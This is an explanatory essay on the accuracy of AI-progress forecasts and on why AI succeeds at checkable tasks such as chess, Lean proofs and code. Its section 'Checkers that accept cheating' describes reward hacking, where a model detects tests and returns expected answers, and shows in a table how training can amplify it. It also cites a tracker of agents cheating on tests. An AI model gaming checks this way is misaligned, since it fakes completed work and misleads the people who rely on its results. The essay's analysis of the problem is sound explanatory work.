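### What researchers expected in 2016

AI researchers did better on an older set of questions. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various things, including 32 narrow tasks such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. An analyst scored the answers in February 2023 and judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had multiplied every waiting time by 1.5 (0.26) or divided it by 1.5 (0.29), so they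 had no strong bias towards predicting too early or too late.

The forecasters expected too much of AI in games and robotics, and too little in writing and coding. They gave an even chance that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by 2020, but it still hadn't by 2023, apparently because no laboratory seriously tried. The count also involved a lot of judgement, and the analyst thought the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

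The researchers' score also benefited from being calculated in 2023, too early for two of their forecasts to count against them. They had given AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, only by 2051, and of posing and proving theorems fit for the best journals only by 2066. The second forecast looks decades too late now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, although a person posed that problem.

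### The panel and the Millennium Prize

Since June 2025 the institute has run monthly surveys of a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues report that it includes 339 experts, among them highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Several forecasts have already proved wrong, mostly because they were too low. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. He was on the panel and forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but AI reached 53%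 a year before the deadline.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' forecasts, made in August and September 2025, of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The experts' median probability was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Respondents who gave low probabilities often argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, or that existing kinds of AI could not produce the necessary ideas.

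AI took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Even so, the panel may get a good score for 2027. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication, so proofs from late 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he put only 2% on 2027 because of this rule. The experts' 10% will therefore score an excellent 0.01, and Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004, even though AI did what they were asked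 about in that period.

The 2030 question has a similar problem, because which forecaster looks better at predicting AI now depends on how quickly the Clay Institute acts. Mayland said 40% and the median expert 20%. If the Institute accepts one of the proofs by 2030, Mayland scores better, with 0.36 to the median expert's 0.64. But the one prize it has awarded came more than seven years after the solution was published. A similar delay would push acceptance past 2030, and Mayland would then score worse, with 0.16 to the median expert's 0.04.

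Just before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July the projected date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of this kind.

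Company leaders, whom many forecasters had discounted, made the closest predictions. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts cited him, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored him or dismissed such statements as corporate talk. A rival company solved one about two months after the year and a half had passed. Todd finds that company leaders in general were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months typically took between six and eighteen.

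### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Another group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most were junior, and most followed the site. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

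| Question | Level shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
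| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, and the organisers updated two of the starting levels. The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and too high on software repairs. They overestimated public concern by a factor of three and underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

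A group that expects fast AI progress will do well in any year when progress is fast, so its accuracy in such a year doesn't show that people who expect AI soon are better forecasters of it. Epoch AI checked this by comparing respondents within the group. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance.

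The scenario *AI 2027* predicted even faster progress. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it too fast overall but still one of the more accurate forecasts. However, it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

### Old base rates or too few questions

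Many forecasters who guessed low had taken their rates of change from a slower period, as their written reasons show. Panellists considered how rarely anyone solves a Millennium problem, and the AI Digest's respondents projected revenue at its old growth rate. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. In Hogarth's terms, they were like the manager whose best applicants have stopped coming, because their experience was accurate for an earlier period but conditions had since changed.

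The sample may also be too small to reveal much about anyone's skill. The survey questions cover overlapping benchmarks, the same few companies supply the results, and nearly all the outcomes fall within about four years of unusually fast progress. No slowdown has yet tested the forecasters who expect fast progress. On the climate questions, the same forecasters used the same methods and missed just as badly in the other direction.

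Reliance on old base rates explains the misses on mathematics and revenue better than bad luck does. Given these misses, a low probability from a superforecaster isn't strong evidence that something won't happen in AI. The misses don't show that superforecasters are worse than other people at forecasting AI, since a habit of expecting little change may produce accurate forecasts again if progress slows.

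Forecasters respond to such results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. If a majority of the panel agrees this century that AGI exists, the superforecasters expect that agreement by 2047 and the experts by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the AI experts'.

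Panellists in the same survey predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and experts and superforecasters gave medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, already close to both year-end forecasts.

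Forecasters can also update too far after a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the Riemann proof, the prediction market price for someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction.

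### Questions that would give an earlier answer

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. If both sides agree in advance on what a result would mean, neither can easily explain it away afterwards.

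The institute's "conditional trees" turn this into a procedure. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their estimate of a distant outcome. The interviewer then asks which event would matter most if that one happened, and so on along each branch. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and how far each answer would shift that estimate. By this measure, the tree questions due in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

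The group had only eight people, and the measure depends on their own predictions of how they would change their minds. A question can score highly because everyone believes it bears on extinction, even if it doesn't. Forecasters can use the trees to get more rounds of feedback on the steps they think lead to the outcome, but not to check whether those are the right steps.

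## Why AI excels where answers can be checked, and how it does elsewhere

The distinction between kind and wicked environments also appears in arguments about what AI itself can learn. *Range* places AI's achievements on a spectrum from kind to wicked, which Epstein summarizes in *How to Succeed in the Age of Automation*. Chess is at the kind end, and a phone can now beat the best human player. Driverless cars are in the middle, because roads have rules but hard problems remain. Cancer research is at the wicked end. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it did much worse in cancer research than advertised. An oncologist told Epstein the difference was that "we know the answers to jeopardy".

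*Range* claims that AI takes longer to succeed in wicked domains, not that it never will. In the lesson, Epstein adds that dealing with human behaviour and adjusting to changes in real time are very difficult for computers, and that these skills will stay valuable for a long time.

Boris Smus, a reader who published notes on *Range*, lists Go with chess among the book's kind domains. Video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 are less orderly, since players act at the same time and see only part of the map. But Quanta Magazine (2018) pointed out that StarCraft II still has a simple goal, wiping out the enemy, that a programmer can turn into a score. A driverless car has no goal that simple. In April 2019, shortly before *Range* came out, OpenAI's system beat the best professional Dota 2 team (Fortune, 2019). Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II.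 A clear score seems to have mattered more to AI's success in these games than orderly rules.

### How a program learns chess by playing itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without studying any human games. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* describes how it learns.

1. The programmers supply the rules. AlphaZero's neural network starts with random settings, so at first it plays badly.
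2. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability. It also estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.
3. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that look promising but also tries others, and then plays the move it explored most.
4. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
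5. The training process adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves AlphaZero chose after exploring, and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays new games.

The exploration in step 3 usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network learns from play slightly better than its own.

AlphaZero learns in an extremely kind environment. It trains on the game it will later play, with the same rules and scoring, so in Hogarth's terms the learning setting (L) equals the target setting (T). It can also gain the equivalent of decades of human experience in a day, so chance results are unlikely to mislead it.

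The match between the learning setting (L) and the target setting (T) is also quite specific. The researchers tried nine changes to the rules of chess and trained a new network from scratch for each. In the version where pawns can move sideways, AlphaZero often gives up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is normally a bad trade. In ordinary chess it strongly favours an opening called the Berlin Defence, which becomes much less prominent when players can't castle. A network trained on one version would therefore make some confident mistakes in another.

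### From games to proofs and code

Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. AI Futures Project guesses in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that this makes up 90% of their training, and simple coding problems and short essays another 9%.

Developers then train the model on checkable tasks, whose results a program can test automatically and reliably. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the checker accepts or rejects each one, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing an answer with the known solution. Training then makes the choices in accepted attempts more likely and those in rejected attempts less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model is much better at producing work that the checker accepts.

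Unlike AlphaZero, a language model trained this way will later face problems that were not in its training. It also learns little from a problem it never solves, because the training makes accepted attempts more likely and that problem has none. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves at least occasionally.

Lean, the language in which Claude wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is about as reliable as a checker can be. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof was 17 million lines long, so a person would need more than six months to read it at one line a second without sleeping. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem.

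Lean would have accepted the same 17-million-line proof from a human author, so the check doesn't show how Claude learned its mathematics. Training on checkable problems may well have helped, but it can't have rewarded a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Claude must have applied skill from other problems. It also had help from Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

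### Checkers that accept cheating

Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. For example, a program may pass software tests by detecting them and returning the expected answers, without doing the work the tests were supposed to measure.

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time, while its cheats pass 90% of the time without doing the task. At first, the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. After each round of training, its cheating rate becomes the share of cheats among the attempts that passed in the previous round.

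| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts the checker accepts | Tasks really done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 1% |

The score quadruples while the model almost stops doing the task. This environment is wicked in Hogarth's original sense, because the feedback is quick and clear but rewards the wrong behaviour, as it did for the typhoid doctor.

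Real training is more complicated, but it tends to favour whichever behaviour passes more often. The same process would favour honest work if the developers improved the checker until the cheat passed only 10% of the time, or if the task were easier and honest attempts passed 95% of the time. Cheating therefore has the greatest advantage on the tasks the model is worst at.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, compares how often AI agents cheat in tests. Some models cheat far more than others. The comparison measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether flawed checkers in training caused the cheating.

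### Freelance work, diagnosis and forecasting

AI is getting better at freelance work even though no program can check the results. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model. The best score had risen about sixteenfold in thirteen months, though the new model still failed on most projects.

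Medicine is an interesting test because Hogarth used the emergency room as an example of a wicked environment. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI reached the right diagnosis more often than the physicians on both very hard cases and more typical emergency ones.

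An environment that is wicked for a physician need not be wicked for an AI. Emergency staff rarely find out what happened to their patients, but a language model can learn from published case reports that include the final diagnosis. However, the study used cases with known answers, like *Jeopardy!* questions, and it tested diagnosis, which Epstein already considered suitable for machines. In a later podcast interview, The Next Chapter's *David Epstein on “Range”*, he said that simple statistical tables had long matched doctors at diagnosis in many cases, and sometimes done better. He thought doctors could contribute more by understanding a patient's life and deciding how to respond to the diagnosis, neither of which the study tested.

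In forecasting tournaments, nobody knows the answers in advance, so a model can't have seen them in its training data. Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, recounts how quickly AI improved at them in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026). He quotes a report that no AI had reached the top 100 in one major competition by the end of 2024. In summer 2025, a system from the London company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament. The 60 questions included how the front lines in Ukraine would move and how much *Superman* would earn in its opening weekend. Mantic's next version came fourth that autumn and beat a weighted average of all the human forecasts.

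Gardner reports that in July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasts slightly less accurate than those of ordinary people and far less accurate than those of superforecasters. He extended the trend since then and expected AI to match superforecasters in about December 2026. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, and Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found a statistical tie between professional forecasters and the best AI systems.

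These results contradict any claim that AI fails whenever rules are unclear or people are involved. But all three tests are scored, since researchers can't measure success without a standard. The tests can't show how well AI would do at, say, advising a government on a policy whose effects nobody can separate from everything else that happened. Developers can also use scored tasks for training, including thousands of forecasting questions that have already closed. An AI that did well after such practice would have learned in a fairly kind environment.

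### Whether the skill carries over

The dispute is about whether training with clear feedback also makes AI good at work without it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates how long it would take for AI to progress from completing month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests to completing them from a vague description without tests. Eli Lifland estimated six months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% range from under one month to almost four years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated three months, and the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated about eighteen.

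Lifland relied mainly on intuition. He reasoned that a long project contains many smaller tasks, so an AI that can do the project with tests has probably already learned most of the skills it would need without them. Jurkovic had some data from METR, which had sorted its software tasks by how messy they were. On messy tasks that take people less than an hour, the best model of early 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time. An earlier model had passed that rate on tidier tasks 15 months before. On longer tasks the lag was seven months, although the best model succeeded on only about 10% of the messy ones. Progress had therefore reached the messier tasks after a delay, but METR could still score all of those tasks.

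Lifland also had doubts, because progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected. He thought AI might be succeeding partly by trying many things and keeping what worked, which would not help much with vague tasks. FutureSearch cited evidence from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that lets participants check their score as they work. AI agents checked theirs 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts about three times, so removing the score would presumably hurt the agents more.

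AI can improve very quickly and still be much better at work that is easy to check than at other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. The same post gives a probability of slightly under 30% that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

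Others argue that such skill stays narrow. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov has argued that machines don't automatically transfer what they learn in closed systems, such as games, to open-ended ones. Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, bases a similar argument on how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human StarCraft II games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A person who played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, less than a 2,500th as much. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because opponents who met it repeatedly had learned its weaknesses. Bouchard concludes that AI will struggle wherever conditions change and there is little new data.

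Text could supply some of the missing experience. It contains arguments, case histories and accounts of failed projects, so a model that learns to predict it may learn much about work that no program can score. Bouchard replies that many skills leave few written records. For instance, therapists rarely publish transcripts of their sessions, and important negotiations happen in private.

Slow work presents a different problem. According to the AI Futures Project's post, training needs more data when an action's consequences take a long time to appear, or when the feedback is noisy or biased. A developer can test a piece of code thousands of times a day. Someone training an AI to run a company could start a thousand simulated companies at once, but a simulation might reward decisions that would fail in a real company. Using people or other AI models as judges gives quicker feedback, but the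 AI may then learn to impress the judges, which is the same problem as with an imperfect checker.

Part of Bouchard's case is now out of date. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and a year later Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, however, so the proof is little evidence about whether AI will learn to do therapy or negotiate. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of transfer, since freelance projects vary widely and have no automatic checker. But we don't know how much the developers trained their models on similar projects, which weakens this evidence. The index also doesn't test Bouchard's main claim, that AI can't keep adapting as a person does over months in the same job.

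### AI forecasters and the future of AI

AI's success in forecasting tournaments shows that a machine can learn to predict many kinds of human affairs a few months ahead, but not that it can predict when transformative AI will arrive. Gardner notes that even superforecasters have demonstrated accuracy only about a year or two ahead, and he expects AI to extend that range somewhat at most. He adds that nobody can measure how well superforecasters predict rare, high-impact events, because there are too few of them.

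AI could practise long-range forecasting in a way that people can't. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2000 and then score its twenty-year forecasts against what happened. This would give the model many rounds of long-range feedback in a short time, as long as the training text contained no later information. But transformative AI didn't arrive in those twenty years, so the model would still have to predict something unlike anything it had practised on.

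Widespread use of AI forecasts could also change what happens. In Gardner's example, if everyone can get the same forecast that the stock market will crash on Friday, people will sell on Thursday or earlier and bring the crash forward.

Short-range questions about AI are more promising. Gardner asked Google's Gemini when AI would consistently outperform the world's best human forecasters, and it predicted June 2027. If people can agree on what "consistently" means, they can soon score that forecast.
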